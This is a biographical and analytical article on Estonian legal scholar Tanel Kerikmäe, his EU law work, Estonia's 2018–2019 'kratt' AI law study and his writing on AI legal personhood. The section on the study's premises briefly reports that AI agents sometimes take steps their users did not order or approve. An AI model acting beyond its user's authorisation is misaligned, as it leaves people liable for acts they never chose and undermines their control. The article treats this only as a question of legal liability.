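# Tanel Kerikmäe: Estonian scholar of European law and of law and technology

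## Career and work on European law

Tanel Kerikmäe (15 August 1969 – 1 August 2025) was an Estonian legal scholar who worked first on European Union law and later on law and technology. He directed the law department of Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech) and was its professor of European legal policy and technology law. In AI law, he is known mainly for a 2018–2019 study that advised the Estonian government on how to legislate for AI. He also co-wrote articles on whether an AI system could hold rights and duties, and took part in the debate over AI in courts. He had written for about twenty years on how a small state should deal with European law before he turned to these subjects.

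### Education and posts

Kerikmäe came from Tartu and studied law there from 1987 to 1992, as Estonia went from Soviet republic to independent state. He then moved to Helsinki for a master's degree and, by 1997, a licentiate, a Nordic research degree between the master's and the doctorate. Both of his Helsinki theses dealt with the European Convention on Human Rights. The CV printed in his doctoral thesis, *Estonia in the European Legal System* (Kerikmäe, 2009), gives these dates and most of those that follow up to 2010.

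From 1997 to 2000 Kerikmäe headed the chair of international and European law at Tartu, where by his own account he started EU law as an academic subject in Estonia. He was then dean of law at two private universities, first as acting dean at Concordia International University Estonia in 2001 and then at Audentes from 2002 to 2008. From 2003 he also held a Jean Monnet chair, a post that the European Commission supports for teaching on European integration.

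Kerikmäe defended his doctorate, in government and politics rather than law, at Tallinn University in December 2009. He was 40 and had run law faculties for most of a decade. In 2009–2010 he also worked for the German development agency GTZ, heading the constitutional reform unit in an EU project on Kyrgyzstan's courts.

Accounts differ on when he became director at TalTech. Katrin Nyman-Metcalf (2025), in *In memoriam*, wrote that he had been there "since 2009" as director of the law department, but 2017 is also given as the date. The thesis CV lists him as *acting* director of the university's law institute in 2008–2009. He also signed a talk as its director, probably around 2012, since the talk cites British guidance from 2011 and the dispute over the eurozone's rescue fund. ETIS's *Tanel Kerikmäe*, his entry in the Estonian research register, confirms the title without a date. Most likely,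 he led the unit from about 2009, under one title or another, and received a new appointment in 2017.

He died unexpectedly while still in the post. TalTech announced that the department's council had chosen Archil Chochia, a senior research fellow who had worked in Kerikmäe's research group, to succeed him from 1 February 2026.

### From restitution to the EU law textbook

Estonian lawyers of Kerikmäe's age began their careers while the country was rebuilding its state, and Nyman-Metcalf named property restitution among his early subjects. A 2006 article on restitution, which he later used in his thesis, concerns the Baltic Germans, a German-speaking minority most of whom left Estonia around the start of the Second World War. He called their case the Achilles heel of Estonia's ownership reform. He found that Estonia turned to constitutional principles to resolve legal crises, but that its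 references to the constitution stayed vague and abstract. He later made much the same criticism of Estonia in the EU.

Kerikmäe's 192-page textbook *Euroopa Liit ja õigus* (The European Union and Law) appeared in 2000, four years before Estonia joined the EU. He described it as the first analytical monograph on European law in Estonian. Nyman-Metcalf almost certainly meant this book when she recalled that in the early 2000s his textbook lay on the desks of most government officials and many private lawyers. She was a friend and co-author writing an obituary, so "most" may be an exaggeration, but Estonian officials had to learn EU law in a few years and had very little else to read on it in their own language.

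Between 2002 and 2004, Kerikmäe wrote three opinions for the Chancellor of Justice, who reviews Estonian laws against the constitution and acts as ombudsman. They dealt with constitutional problems of EU accession, a draft accession law, and how the planned European Constitution would affect Estonia's own. In 2005, ministries consulted him on matters including the validity of the 1920 Tartu Peace Treaty and an EU directive on long-term residents.

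### The argument for constitutional dialogue

The thesis combines five earlier publications to examine how far Estonia's legal system had adapted, in thinking as well as practice, to the EU legal order.

Kerikmäe began with a fairly modest idea of the rule of law, that it exists where those subject to the law broadly understand the scope and limits of their rights and duties. He added criteria from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. Laws must be public, reasonably clear, free of contradiction, stable and not retroactive. They must not demand the impossible, and officials must follow them. Kerikmäe thought that a constitution with a clear status secures all this within a state.

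EU membership complicates the arrangement because EU law takes precedence over national law. Kerikmäe did not dispute this, and he called the supranational character of EU law an axiom. But he feared that judges and officials would apply EU measures without interpreting them in the light of their own constitution. It would then be unclear what the constitution still governed, and political convenience could be treated as legal duty. He also did not think the EU's own standards were a sufficient safeguard. The EU treaties declare that the Union is founded on the rule of law, and the Court of Justice described the former European Community in the same way in *Les Verts* (1986). Kerikmäe still doubted that the EU could be clearly classified as a *Rechtsstaat*, the German term for a state bound by law.

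In the talk already mentioned, *Kas Euroopa Liit on õigusriik?* (Is the European Union a state governed by law?), Kerikmäe answered that it was not always one. One problem was overregulation. Thirty EU acts applied to medicines, he said, and anyone with a question about working time had to combine a general directive, special directives for transport and the judgments of the Court of Justice. On Fuller's criteria this is a defect of clarity. It is weak evidence of anything worse, because medicines are heavily regulated everywhere and he gave no example of two acts that contradict each other.

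His remedy was constitutional dialogue, two-way communication between the EU and its member states about constitutional principles. He distinguished it from negotiation, in which a state tries to protect its interests, because in a dialogue both sides learn and look for the best result for both.

The mechanism works mainly through courts. The EU needs national courts to accept its law, because their acceptance gives its legal policy legitimacy. National courts have to use EU law actively and treat their own constitution as a source for interpreting it. The Court of Justice can then draw on their judgments, and Kerikmäe noted that it was increasingly using comparisons between them. He also cited *Omega* (2004), in which German authorities had banned a laser game that simulated killing, on the ground that it offended human dignity, a principle of the German constitution. The Court of Justice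 let the ban stand although it restricted trade in services between member states.

For practising lawyers he proposed a test to run before they apply any EU norm:

- **Substance:** does the norm respect legitimate expectations and leave fundamental rights intact?
- **Form:** does it satisfy proportionality, legal certainty and equal treatment, and does it avoid retroactive effect?
- **Procedure:** did the EU follow the required steps in making it?

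Under the last heading, he also warned that lawyers have to work out how far an act binds rather than rely on its label. A regulation is supposed to bind in the same terms everywhere, but he read Regulation 805/2004, which created a European enforcement order for uncontested debts, as more of a coordinating device that left states wide discretion.

Kerikmäe summed up a member state's choice as one between a "rigid" and a "dynamic" doctrine.

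| | Rigid approach | Dynamic approach |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between EU and national law | Communication runs one way; the state assumes that EU interests already include its own | The state seeks a dialogue between equals and tests EU norms against constitutional principles |
| Interpretation | Automatic and grammatical; only the Court of Justice interprets | Looks to the purpose of the norm; earlier judgments and scholarship carry weight |
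| Conflict between norms | The national rule gives way in advance, unless EU law itself allows an exception | Lawyers expect conflict; the national rule gives way unless they find an argument for it in common European values |
| National constitution | A text that acknowledges the supremacy of EU law | A "living instrument" that guards the state's position in the EU |
| Rule of law | The EU alone defines it | The most important criterion, independent of political and economic developments |

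Kerikmäe concluded that Estonia had taken the rigid approach. His main evidence was the Supreme Court's case law and the act that amended the constitution for EU membership. In a later article from Palacký University in Olomouc, he argued that Estonia did not adequately protect the rule of law as a member state, and that the court's leading opinion on EU law showed that judges were unwilling to take part in a dialogue. He returned to the same theme in *Estonia as an EU member state* (2011), a chapter in a volume on constitutional change in Central and Eastern Europe.

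In the talk he added that Estonians often treated EU law as "foreign law", and that their debate over the eurozone's rescue fund had rambled because it lacked a legal framework. Unlike other states, Estonia had no written instructions for its officials on applying EU law.

One problem with this evidence is that Kerikmäe built the two columns himself, from the work of several dozen scholars, and put everything attractive into one of them. In the full table, the rigid state uses the rule of law as an excuse for ranking political and economic realities above legal norms, a description of themselves that few defenders of EU supremacy would accept. With the choice framed this way, calling Estonia rigid comes close to calling it wrong. He also overreached in blaming the failure of the European Constitution on a lack of dialogue. French and Dutch voters rejected it in referendums in 2005, and it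 is hard to see how better dialogue between courts would have changed their minds.

The more serious objection is that EU law might not apply uniformly. It is useful largely because the same rule holds in Tallinn and in Lisbon. If lawyers in every member state first test a norm against their own constitution, it may hold in some states and not in others, and a government that dislikes a rule will have a respectable reason to delay implementing it. Kerikmäe was aware of the risk. He mentioned an "obstinacy doctrine" in the research on compliance, according to which states put their own economic and political advantage first when they implement EU law, and he conceded that the more influential members submit to EU law less.

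The partial reply in the dynamic column is that the national rule still loses by default when norms conflict. An appeal to national interest alone cannot save it, because the argument has to come from values that Europeans share. Kerikmäe had also argued in a 1998 article that uniformity was less secure than it looked, because the place of international law in the EU's legal order was so unclear that nobody could always predict how courts would interpret EU law.

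The reply leaves open who decides. Since *Foto-Frost* (1987), the Court of Justice has reserved for itself the power to declare an EU act invalid, and a national court that doubts an act's validity must refer the question to it. If Kerikmäe's test leads to such a reference, it does not harm uniformity, and national judges need only be more willing to refer questions. The objection stands if the test instead leads a national judge to set the EU norm aside. The model he recommended to Estonian officials does not help his case either, because it counts as negotiation by his own distinction. Under that model, British guidance from 2011, civil servants were to make sure that EU directives did not leave British firms worse placed than their competitors in other member states.

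### The turn to technology law

Kerikmäe continued to work on EU law, co-writing commentary on the treaty articles about the euro in 2016 and about customs duties in 2021. His work also expanded into technology as Estonia built digital public services and the EU regulated digital markets. By 2016 he was writing with Sandra Särav and Agnes Kasper on e-residency, the scheme that gives foreigners an Estonian digital identity. The e-Governance Conference's 2018 speaker biography, *Tanel Kerikmäe*, credits him with creating a law and technology research group that won funding from the European Commission, NATO and the US aid agency USAID, among others.

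The group's official title covered the EU's policy and rules for digital markets and technologies, as well as their use in partner countries outside the Union. The title shows how Kerikmäe moved from European law to law and technology, since much of the group's subject matter was EU law applied to new technologies. TalTech's *Õiguse instituudi 2021 TA aastaaruanne*, the law department's research report for 2021, lists cryptocurrencies, smart contracts, 3D printing, digital evidence and AI among the topics, along with privacy and the EU's data protection regulation. The members included Nyman-Metcalf, Chochia and five doctoral students. In the same year, the department opened a Legal Lab to sell training and legal analysis to outside clients.

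He wrote most of his publications from these years with co-authors. The collections he edited include *Regulating eTechnologies in the European Union*, *The Law of the Baltic States* and *Digital Development of the European Union*. In 2020 he also co-edited *The EU in the 21st Century* and a Spanish-language volume on AI that contrasted regional differences with the prospect of universal rules. He was editor-in-chief of the *TalTech Journal of European Studies*, which was called the *Baltic Journal of European Studies* until 2020.

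The TalTech library's bibliography lists 348 records under Kerikmäe's name, but these include newspaper pieces and a doctoral thesis by a student in his group. In his speaker biography on the University of Vigo's page *Tanel Kerikmäe*, he put the total at more than 150 articles and other publications.

Most of his ties abroad were with Ukraine and Asia. He held an honorary doctorate from Yaroslav Mudryi National Law University in Kharkiv and was a foreign member of Ukraine's National Academy of Legal Sciences. According to the Ho Chi Minh City University of Law's *In Memoriam* (2025), he had taught postgraduates and supervised doctoral students there since 2017, and the university made him an honorary professor in 2019. ETIS also lists him as an academic associate of the National University of Singapore's research centre for technology, robotics, AI and law. In 2021 Palacký University in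 Olomouc invited him to be a research fellow on a project about the EU's digital sovereignty.

The advisory work is harder to attribute to him personally. TalTech's departmental overview, *Uurmisrühmade ülevaated 2020*, credits his group with contributing to UNESCO's recommendation on AI and with an analysis for Bolt, the Estonian ride-hailing company, of its workers' legal status. In 2021 members of the group supplied legal expertise to consultancies working for the European Commission, on topics including transparency in political advertising. The Vigo biography is the only source for his advice to the World Health Organization and the consultancy Deloitte, and for his teaching at Nagoya.

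According to the Vigo biography, Kerikmäe headed the research group that prepared a legal strategy on AI for the Government Office, which serves Estonia's prime minister and cabinet. The 2020 overview also records a study on civil liability for AI that Tatjana Evas wrote for the European Parliament. TalTech lists it under Thomas Hoffmann's private law group, so it does not count as Kerikmäe's work.

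## The 2018–2019 study of AI law for the Estonian government

In Estonian folklore, a kratt is a creature that works for people but needs watching. Estonian officials borrowed the name for practical AI applications that perform a set function, such as a chatbot on an agency's website or a program that checks satellite images to see whether farmers have mown their fields. Nyman-Metcalf explains in *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison* that the familiar figure was meant to help people who find the technology mysterious.

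In March 2018 the Government Office and the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications set up an expert group to prepare for wider use of AI. One open question was whether Estonia needed a dedicated AI statute, or "kratt law". In October the Government Office put a legal study out to tender, to learn which AI systems Estonians planned to use and how the law should treat them. The study also had an economic motive. Kerikmäe, Minn and Pärgmäe described the study in a 2019 legal journal article, *Kuidas elada koos krattidega?* (How to live with kratts?), and argued that countries with clear rules and effective supervision could gain an advantage in attracting investment.

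TalTech carried out the study with the law firm Tehver and Partners between December 2018 and April 2019. The team first searched existing law for problems, then assessed impacts and likely developments, and then did preparatory work for a possible bill. It compared countries with similar legal systems and checked its ideas against EU law to avoid duplicating EU rules or overregulating. It interviewed companies that built or used kratts, ministry experts and staff of the bodies that fund businesses. Interest groups joined the discussions, but the authors mention no interviews with people who had been subject to automated decisions.

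The recommendations were the work of a group. Kerikmäe is the first author of the article, and the Justice Ministry later cited the final report under his name. But the government's expert group, which called itself Estonia's AI Taskforce (2019) in English, attached a membership list to its own report that names Reet Pärgmäe, a TalTech project manager, as head of the legal working group. The list includes Kerikmäe and Nyman-Metcalf as professors, so her later account of the study is a participant's. Officials from most ministries also took part.

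### Findings by field

The group concluded that Estonia could amend particular laws without changing the foundations of its legal system. The clearest obstacles were in administrative procedure, where the general rules assume that a human official acts in person, for instance by signing a document. The group proposed dropping such requirements wherever a procedure could do without a human, given society's values and the need to protect people's rights. Agencies would tell people about a kratt's decision where necessary and give them a way to challenge it, with a human always responsible for the final stage of review. If the decision involved discretion, agencies would also disclose the exact parameters behind it. This is hard to do for a system that learns, because even its developer may be unable to say why it reached a particular result.

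The group's main idea was attribution, a legal rule that treats what a system does as the act of a particular person, company or public body. If an agency used a kratt for a public task, the law would treat the agency as having acted. For the private sector, Kerikmäe and colleagues wrote only that a similar general rule deserved consideration, under which a kratt's actions would be treated as its user's. The taskforce went further in its English report, writing that the law should treat them that way.

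Attribution alone does not make anyone pay. If a shop's ordering program buys 1,000 chairs instead of 100, then under the rule the shop has placed the order. If a delivery robot knocks someone over, its operator has likewise done so, but under ordinary liability the operator can still avoid paying by showing that it was not at fault.

Strict liability, a duty to pay for harm even without fault, closes this gap. Estonian law already imposes it on those who control a "source of greater danger". Courts and legislators in various countries have treated motor vehicles, buildings, main switchboards and nuclear power stations as such sources. The group saw no immediate need to add kratts, since most software endangers nobody merely by running, and the taskforce preferred to let judges decide case by case. But the group wanted further work on kratts that directly affect life and health, as in medicine.

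The study confusingly used the word "superkratt" both for these dangerous systems and for a hypothetical system that acts wholly independently with a will of its own. A program that doses medicine, for example, may well be a superkratt in the first sense without having anything like that independence or will.

The group discussed voluntary or compulsory insurance for risky devices under limited human control. The user would compensate the victim even without being at fault, and could then seek a share from a developer or manufacturer that had failed in its own duties. Estonia's AI Taskforce justified this by arguing that those who benefit from self-learning software should bear the risk of its errors, even unpredictable ones. But the developer also benefits, and usually knows the system far better. The arrangement is easier to defend because it lets victims claim from the one party they can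 probably identify.

In criminal law, the group considered indirect perpetration, the doctrine under which someone commits an offence through another. Estonian law accepted only a human being as the instrument, and the group suggested accepting a kratt as well. If a company used a kratt to commit an offence, the act would be attributed to both the company and the board member, manager or other competent person who had most directly controlled the kratt's use. The group expected this to solve most problems of attribution. It probably would when somebody deliberately uses a kratt to commit fraud, but it helps much less in the case the group called central, where a kratt learns bad things on its own, because there may be nobody who intended the offence.

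Manufacturers were already strictly liable for product defects unless they could prove that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. But consumers had to prove the damage, the unlawful act or omission, and the causal link between them. That may be impossible with a complex system, so the group wanted a review of the burden of proof, but advised waiting for the European Commission's work on product liability. The group also asked whether an algorithm could count as a standard term in a consumer contract, which a court could strike down as unfair, and how anyone could check whether a contract had been performed if they did not know the algorithm.

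The group saw no need for new general rules on data protection. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data whatever technology handles them, and the group limited itself to recommendations on matters such as profiling and automated decisions. That was somewhat optimistic, because a law can cover AI and still leave people unsure what it requires. *Is European Data Protection Toxic for Innovative AI?* attributes this uncertainty to the GDPR's unclear wording.

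### Why no kratt law, personhood or register

The group gave two main reasons against a single law. First, kratts are and will remain human tools, because they carry out tasks that humans set and express human will, directly or indirectly, even when they seem to have great freedom. Second, a superkratt with its own will was not possible at the time or in the near future, so there was none to regulate.

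Neither reason is decisive. Cars are also human tools, and Estonia regulates them under a Traffic Act. Nyman-Metcalf reports a better argument from the study, that the issues were too varied for one law and much of the technology was too immature to regulate meaningfully. A kratt that sorts letters and one that steers a bus raise few of the same legal questions, apart from who is responsible for them.

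The taskforce also rejected legal personhood for AI, which would let an AI hold rights and duties in its own name. It wrote that personhood would create an illusion of legal certainty without solving the problem of liability. This objection is practical rather than philosophical. A kratt with no money cannot compensate anyone, so a human or a company would still have to provide the money.

The taskforce thought a central register of systems without legal personhood would be unreasonable regulation before any need for it had arisen. It thought open standards and information exchange would be enough.

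### A wrongly refused benefit

Suppose an Estonian agency uses a kratt to decide unemployment benefit claims, and the kratt misreads an employment record and refuses a woman who qualifies. Under the group's proposals, the agency is responsible to her as if one of its officials had refused the claim. It cannot blame the developer, and the taskforce also ruled out blaming errors in the data. The agency may be able to recover money from the developer under their contract, but she does not have to wait for that.

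She can challenge the refusal, and a human must make the final decision. If the reviewer finds that she met the conditions, she gets her benefit. Damages for further losses, such as a penalty for late rent, are less certain. The taskforce wrote that harm would count as wrongful if the state had not taken sufficient measures, before and during use, to make sure the kratt worked properly. An agency that had carefully tested and monitored its system might argue that it owed her only the benefit.

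She also has to know that something went wrong. The proposals help a claimant who complains, but a person who trusts the refusal has no reason to complain.

### The strategy and the article with Pärn-Lee

In its report of May 2019, the taskforce adopted the study's main conclusions. On 25 July 2019, the cabinet approved *Estonia's national artificial intelligence strategy 2019-2021*, under which the government planned to spend at least 10 million euros, mostly on getting agencies and companies to use AI and on training specialists. The strategy's only legal item repeated that the legal system needed no fundamental change and gave the Justice Ministry until June 2020 to send parliament a set of amendments. The government called these amendments the "kratt-law" package, keeping a name that had earlier referred to a proposed single law.

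Kerikmäe returned to the subject in a talk in Bratislava in February 2020, *Estonian AI legal strategy*, on state liability, awareness and privacy. He and Evelin Pärn-Lee, a TalTech researcher who had also belonged to the legal working group, developed it further in *Legal dilemmas of Estonian artificial intelligence strategy* (2020), in the journal *AI & Society*. They argued that AI was far more overwhelming than the digital public services Estonia was known for, and that a state should presumably settle its political and economic strategy for AI before its legal standards.

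They saw the EU's state aid rules as one constraint on such a strategy. These rules severely restrict public support for companies and make it subject to the Commission's prior approval, whereas the United States and China have no comparably centralised regime. This is a handicap for very large subsidies, but it mattered less for Estonia's plans, because the taskforce had proposed grants of at most 200,000 euros per AI product. EU rules at the time let a state give a company that much over three years without approval, and also exempted many larger research grants.

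The authors returned to attribution when they discussed competition law, citing the Court of Justice's *Eturas* judgment (2016) about Lithuanian travel agencies that shared an online booking system. The system's administrator had sent the agencies a message about a cap on discounts and then built the cap into the system. Agencies that knew of the message and did nothing to distance themselves from it could be liable for taking part in a cartel. A company can therefore be liable for what shared software does to its prices, even if its own part was passive. The taskforce had left open whether the person who wrote the software should be liable too.

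### The Justice Ministry's alternative

Two months after the deadline for the amendments, the ministry went against the study's advice and proposed a separate new law on "algorithmic systems". The proposal, Justiitsministeerium's *Algoritmiliste süsteemide mõjude reguleerimise väljatöötamise kavatsus* (2020), is a statement of intent to legislate dated 14 August. The law would cover kratts and also ordinary programs that do not learn, since both can affect people's fundamental rights.

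Under the outline, anyone planning to use a high-risk system would first have to write an assessment of its effects on those rights. Users would have to explain the logic of such systems in advance and keep them under continuous human oversight. By this the ministry meant risk management and periodic checks rather than a person reading every decision. A state authority would hear complaints. The ministry also regretted that Estonia had no overview of the kratts in use, because without one nobody could tell which needed a specific legal basis or extra safeguards.

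Events abroad explain much of this. In Spain, a program left 500,000 people without an electricity subsidy they may have been entitled to. In Sweden, a faulty program with an error rate of 10–15% stopped payments to 70,000 unemployed people. In Houston, a school authority that had used an algorithm in dismissing teachers could not explain in court how the algorithm worked, and said the technology was outside its control.

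The study's attribution rule would have ruled out Houston's excuse, but the teachers would still not have known why they lost their jobs. Attribution applies after the harm is done, usually one claimant at a time, and identifies whom the victim can pursue. The ministry wanted agencies to find the fault before it harmed 70,000 people. But the ministry's evidence came almost entirely from abroad, and it conceded that it had no data showing widespread violations by existing systems in Estonia.

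The sharpest disagreement concerned automated decisions by agencies. The Ministry of Justice quoted a provision from the study's final report that would have let any administrative body issue decisions without direct human intervention. The ministry warned that such an unconditional general power could breach the constitution, which requires the state to act on the basis of law and guarantees people a proper procedure. Taxation, immigration and social benefits each need their own safeguards. The ministry would allow an automated decision only where the official had no discretion and a specific statute permitted it.

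This objection was awkward for Kerikmäe, who had spent years urging Estonian lawyers to test legal norms against their constitution. The group had coupled automation with information, a right of challenge and human review. But safeguards that come after the decision do not resolve the objection about discretion. If the law requires an official to weigh a person's circumstances, an agency that leaves the weighing entirely to a program does not comply.

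On most other points the two plans were compatible, and Estonia could have adopted both. The ministry left out civil liability because it expected the EU to deal with it, and the study contained little on preventing discrimination or monitoring systems in use.

In the end, Estonia adopted neither as a general law. The ministry had hoped its act would be in force in 2022, but in April 2021 the European Commission proposed an EU-wide AI regulation. The government gave up the national law and, according to Nyman-Metcalf, took an active part in the EU negotiations instead. According to a country profile from the Qatari university HBKU, the 2022–2023 strategy turned to gaps specific to Estonia, notably the conditions for automatic administrative decisions. Digital Watch's *Estonia's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (Kratt Strategy) for 2022–2023* also lists civil liability rules for AI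 among the plans.

According to Nyman-Metcalf, Estonia currently has no single act on AI or automated decisions, and agencies rely on authorisations in the laws of their own field. The ministry had wanted a similar arrangement for automated decisions, but with a general law as well. Spending has meanwhile grown, and the Polish research institute IES (2026) puts the budget of the 2024–2026 kratt plan at 85 million euros. In March 2025, Kerikmäe gave a talk in Vaasa, Finland, titled *AI related strategic positions, challenges and developments of public and private sector in Estonia*.

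### The study's premises in late 2026

The group's first premise was that existing law needed only limited changes, but the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, goes well beyond that. It sets duties according to the risk of a use, and it classes as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. The agency in the example above would have to assess its kratt's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and assign people to oversee it. The claimant could demand an explanation of the kratt's role in the decision. The act also requires public authorities to register their use of high-risk systems in a new EU database, a version of the register that the taskforce thought unreasonable. As adopted, the act applied most of these duties from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those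 for uses like this one until as late as December 2027.

The advice to Estonia was still not a mistake, because the group intended to build on EU law, and a national statute passed in 2021 or 2022 would have needed rewriting almost at once. As the group wanted, the act places duties on people, companies and public bodies and gives AI no legal personhood. But the group expected amendments to scattered laws to be enough, and EU legislators decided otherwise. Estonia also hasn't removed all the obstacles the group set out to remove. The National Audit Office of Estonia's *Overview of the development of AI solutions in public sector organisations* (2025) still lists legal constraints among the main ones, alongside poor data, lack of skills and IT infrastructure.

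Waiting for the EU was worthwhile on product liability. A new directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, but the claimant shows that it is likely, the court must presume it unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption. This largely addresses the group's concern about the burden of proof. It does not help the woman refused a benefit, because the directive covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data.

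Waiting for EU rules produced nothing for private claims that don't involve a defective product. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but it announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year. National law therefore still mostly determines whether a company is liable for its kratt in such cases. The general attribution rule that Kerikmäe and his co-authors thought worth considering in 2019 is more useful now, because the EU has dropped the rules that might have made it unnecessary.

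The second premise is that kratts remain human tools and an independent superkratt is not near. This is harder to test because part of it is a definition. If a kratt expresses its user's will even when the user has given it great freedom, almost nothing it does could count against the claim that it is a tool. In 2019 the typical kratt was a chatbot or an image classifier, so this hardly mattered. By late 2026, AI agents write and run software, send messages and make purchases with little supervision, and they sometimes take steps that their users did not order and would not have approved.

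Such an agent is not a superkratt in the group's sense, since a person still sets its task, but it is hard to say that every step expresses that person's will. The group's two categories leave no separate place for a system that pursues a human goal by means no human chose. Attribution works fairly well for such a system, because the user is responsible for what the agent does whether or not anyone foresaw it. Criminal law and fault-based liability work less well, since they depend on what the user intended or should have prevented, and the user may have had no idea what the agent would do.

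## Legal personhood and responsibility for autonomous systems

The law could make an AI agent itself responsible for its acts instead of attributing them to its user, but the agent would then need a legal status of its own. Kerikmäe, Müürsepp, Henri Mart Pihl, Ondrej Hamuľák and Hovsep Kocharyan (2020) considered two such statuses in *Legal Person- or Agenthood of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* and concluded that there was no need to think seriously about either. Their conclusion agrees with the advice against AI personality that the Estonian government had received a year earlier.

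### Persons and agents

Pihl defined both terms in *The Risks and Challenges of Legal Person- or Agenthood of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a bachelor's thesis that Kerikmäe supervised. A legal person, in Pihl's definition, is a subject of rights and duties. Human beings are natural persons. Companies and other organisations are persons because legislators chose to make them so, which lets them own property, sign contracts and go to court. Everything else is an object over which persons hold rights.

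Legal agenthood is narrower than legal personhood. An agent deals with third parties on behalf of a principal and under the principal's control. The agent's agreements bind the principal as long as the agent stays within its authority. An AI system with this status could conclude a contract for a company without having assets or liabilities of its own.

Pihl's examples include VITAL, a program that a Hong Kong investment firm appointed to its board in 2014. It had observer status but could vote on whether to invest in a company. Another example is Sophia, a humanoid robot that was given citizenship by Saudi Arabia in 2017. Both decisions were probably made more for publicity than for legal effect. Pihl saw no current need for either status but thought legislators should consider a separate category for AI.

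Agenthood could leave other people worse off than the attribution rule would, though it seems the safer of the two. Under the attribution rule, the shop whose program ordered too many chairs counts as having placed the order itself. If the program were an agent, the shop could argue that it had authorised only 100. Courts often protect a seller who reasonably believed that the agent had authority. Where they don't, the seller can usually claim compensation from a human agent who exceeded their authority, but a program has no assets to pay it with.

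### What AI lacks

The 2020 article considered the question on both moral and practical grounds. Kerikmäe and colleagues accepted that AI performed several tasks better than humans and even behaved like them to some extent. They also addressed the comparison with slaves and indigenous peoples whose legal status was once in dispute, answering that those disputes always concerned living members of *Homo sapiens*.

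*Tool or Colleague?* recounts that the American legal scholar Lawrence Solum, in an early article on AI personhood, had also sensed that refusing personhood to AI resembled slave owners' refusal of constitutional rights to slaves. The point about species is a fair reply to anyone who treats the two cases as equivalent, because the law had denied slaves a status that other humans already had. But it cannot settle who may be a *legal* person, since companies are legal persons without being human.

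The authors also argued that personhood or agenthood would mean imposing obligations on AI, which would require giving it certain rights. Compensation is probably the clearest example, since a system with a duty to pay for damage needs a right to hold money. The authors thought that humans were not ready to grant such rights and might never be.

The article's keywords include "the missing something argument", a name that goes back to Solum. It covers objections that AI lacks some quality a person must have, such as a soul, consciousness, feelings, interests or free will. Solum was not persuaded. We cannot observe these qualities directly in other people either, and Solum thought that experience of living with AI systems would have to decide the matter. The 2020 conclusion is more cautious than the general argument, because it is only that *existing* systems were still too far removed from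 humans.

### Moral judgement in the 2017 article

In *Ethical Lawyer or Moral Computer* (2017), Kerikmäe and Müürsepp, with Sandra Särav and Archil Chochia, asked why lawyers distrust computers and whether a computer could ever make a moral judgement.

They discussed moral judgement using a thought experiment by the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. An omniscient person writes a complete description of the world, including every movement of every body and every state of mind, but the book contains no ethical judgement and nothing that logically implies one. The authors inferred that even an omniscient computer might be confused by ethical judgements and might not notice the difference between facts and values. They wrote that people tolerate a bad tennis player but not a liar with no interest in stopping, while a computer could only tolerate both or neither.

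I don't think the inference works, a philosopher might say, because the writer of Wittgenstein's book is a human being.

If facts alone can't give a model values, they can't give people values either. People learn their values largely from other people, and a language model learns human judgements in a roughly similar way, by training on human writing. Current models easily distinguish the bad tennis player from the liar.

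The article's second argument has lasted better. In John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese gives correct answers in Chinese by following a manual, so correct answers do not prove understanding. Searle held that thought has to be *about* something, and that brains achieve this through causal powers that a program does not gain just by running. A machine with equivalent powers could think, however, and Kerikmäe and colleagues suggested that it might also be able to distinguish facts from values. They conceded that understanding might not matter if the results were right, but automation that affects people's fate would then have to be especially reliable.

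The distrust in the article's subtitle also had more ordinary causes. Lawyers saw the computer as a storehouse of cases and statutes, while computer scientists saw law as a collection of facts and correct principles. The authors also blamed one-sided legal training. But they took seriously what they called the rigidity argument, that legislators cannot foresee every situation, so somebody has to judge the exceptions.

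They illustrated the difficulty with Michael Frayn's novel *The Tin Men*, in which an engineer puts robots on a sinking raft to test their morals. The first robot sacrifices itself for anything. Samaritan II does so only for a creature as intelligent as itself, so two such robots drown together. Samaritan III sacrifices itself for a more intelligent creature, but measures intelligence by head size. The authors wanted a Samaritan IV that would follow human methods of legal interpretation and leave values to people.

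Both articles therefore leave moral responsibility with humans. The 2017 article leaves open the possibility that a future computer might really understand human life. The 2020 article is stricter because it also makes a machine's rights depend on what humans are willing to grant, so a machine could meet all of Searle's requirements and still have no rights.

The premise about distance is now out of date as far as behaviour is concerned. The 2017 article reported the prevailing opinion that no computer had passed the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a human by questioning both. Language models have since passed it. Whether they feel or understand anything is still an open question, so the "missing something" argument can still be made, but personhood now needs serious thought.

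### Personhood as a legal tool

The best argument for AI personhood does not depend on AI resembling humans. Companies are legal persons although they have no feelings, and nobody gave them that status because they deserved it. Brakel (2026) recounts in *Should AIs be people too?* that the Dutch East India Company became a legal person in 1602 and could then own property, make contracts and sue as a single entity. In *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI*, Forrest, a former US judge, calls legal personhood a flexible and political concept. Legislators could choose the rights and duties that suit their purpose, giving an AI system a bank account and a duty to pay for damage but no vote.

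In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a special legal status for the most sophisticated robots. The attraction of such a status is that a victim could claim compensation from the system itself when no human intended the harm or could have prevented it. Some supporters also argue that it would make AI safer, because a system that could own property and enforce contracts would gain more from trading with humans than from fighting them, much as people and companies do. The Commission never proposed the status, and by October 2020 the Parliament was saying that AI systems had no legal personality.

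Opponents reply that the status would shield the people behind the system. A firm could set up an AI entity, have it take risks the firm would not take in its own name, and let it fail when things go wrong. Brakel makes this argument for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, and compares the entity to a foreign subsidiary.

The comparison also weakens the objection, because companies already use subsidiaries in this way and the law still allows them. Legislators could require an AI person to hold capital or carry insurance. But motor insurance compensates accident victims without making the car a person, and once somebody has to fund the compensation, personhood adds very little. It might help where an agent has no identifiable owner or user, because its actions then cannot be attributed to anyone, but requiring every agent to have a responsible owner would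 resolve most such cases more simply.

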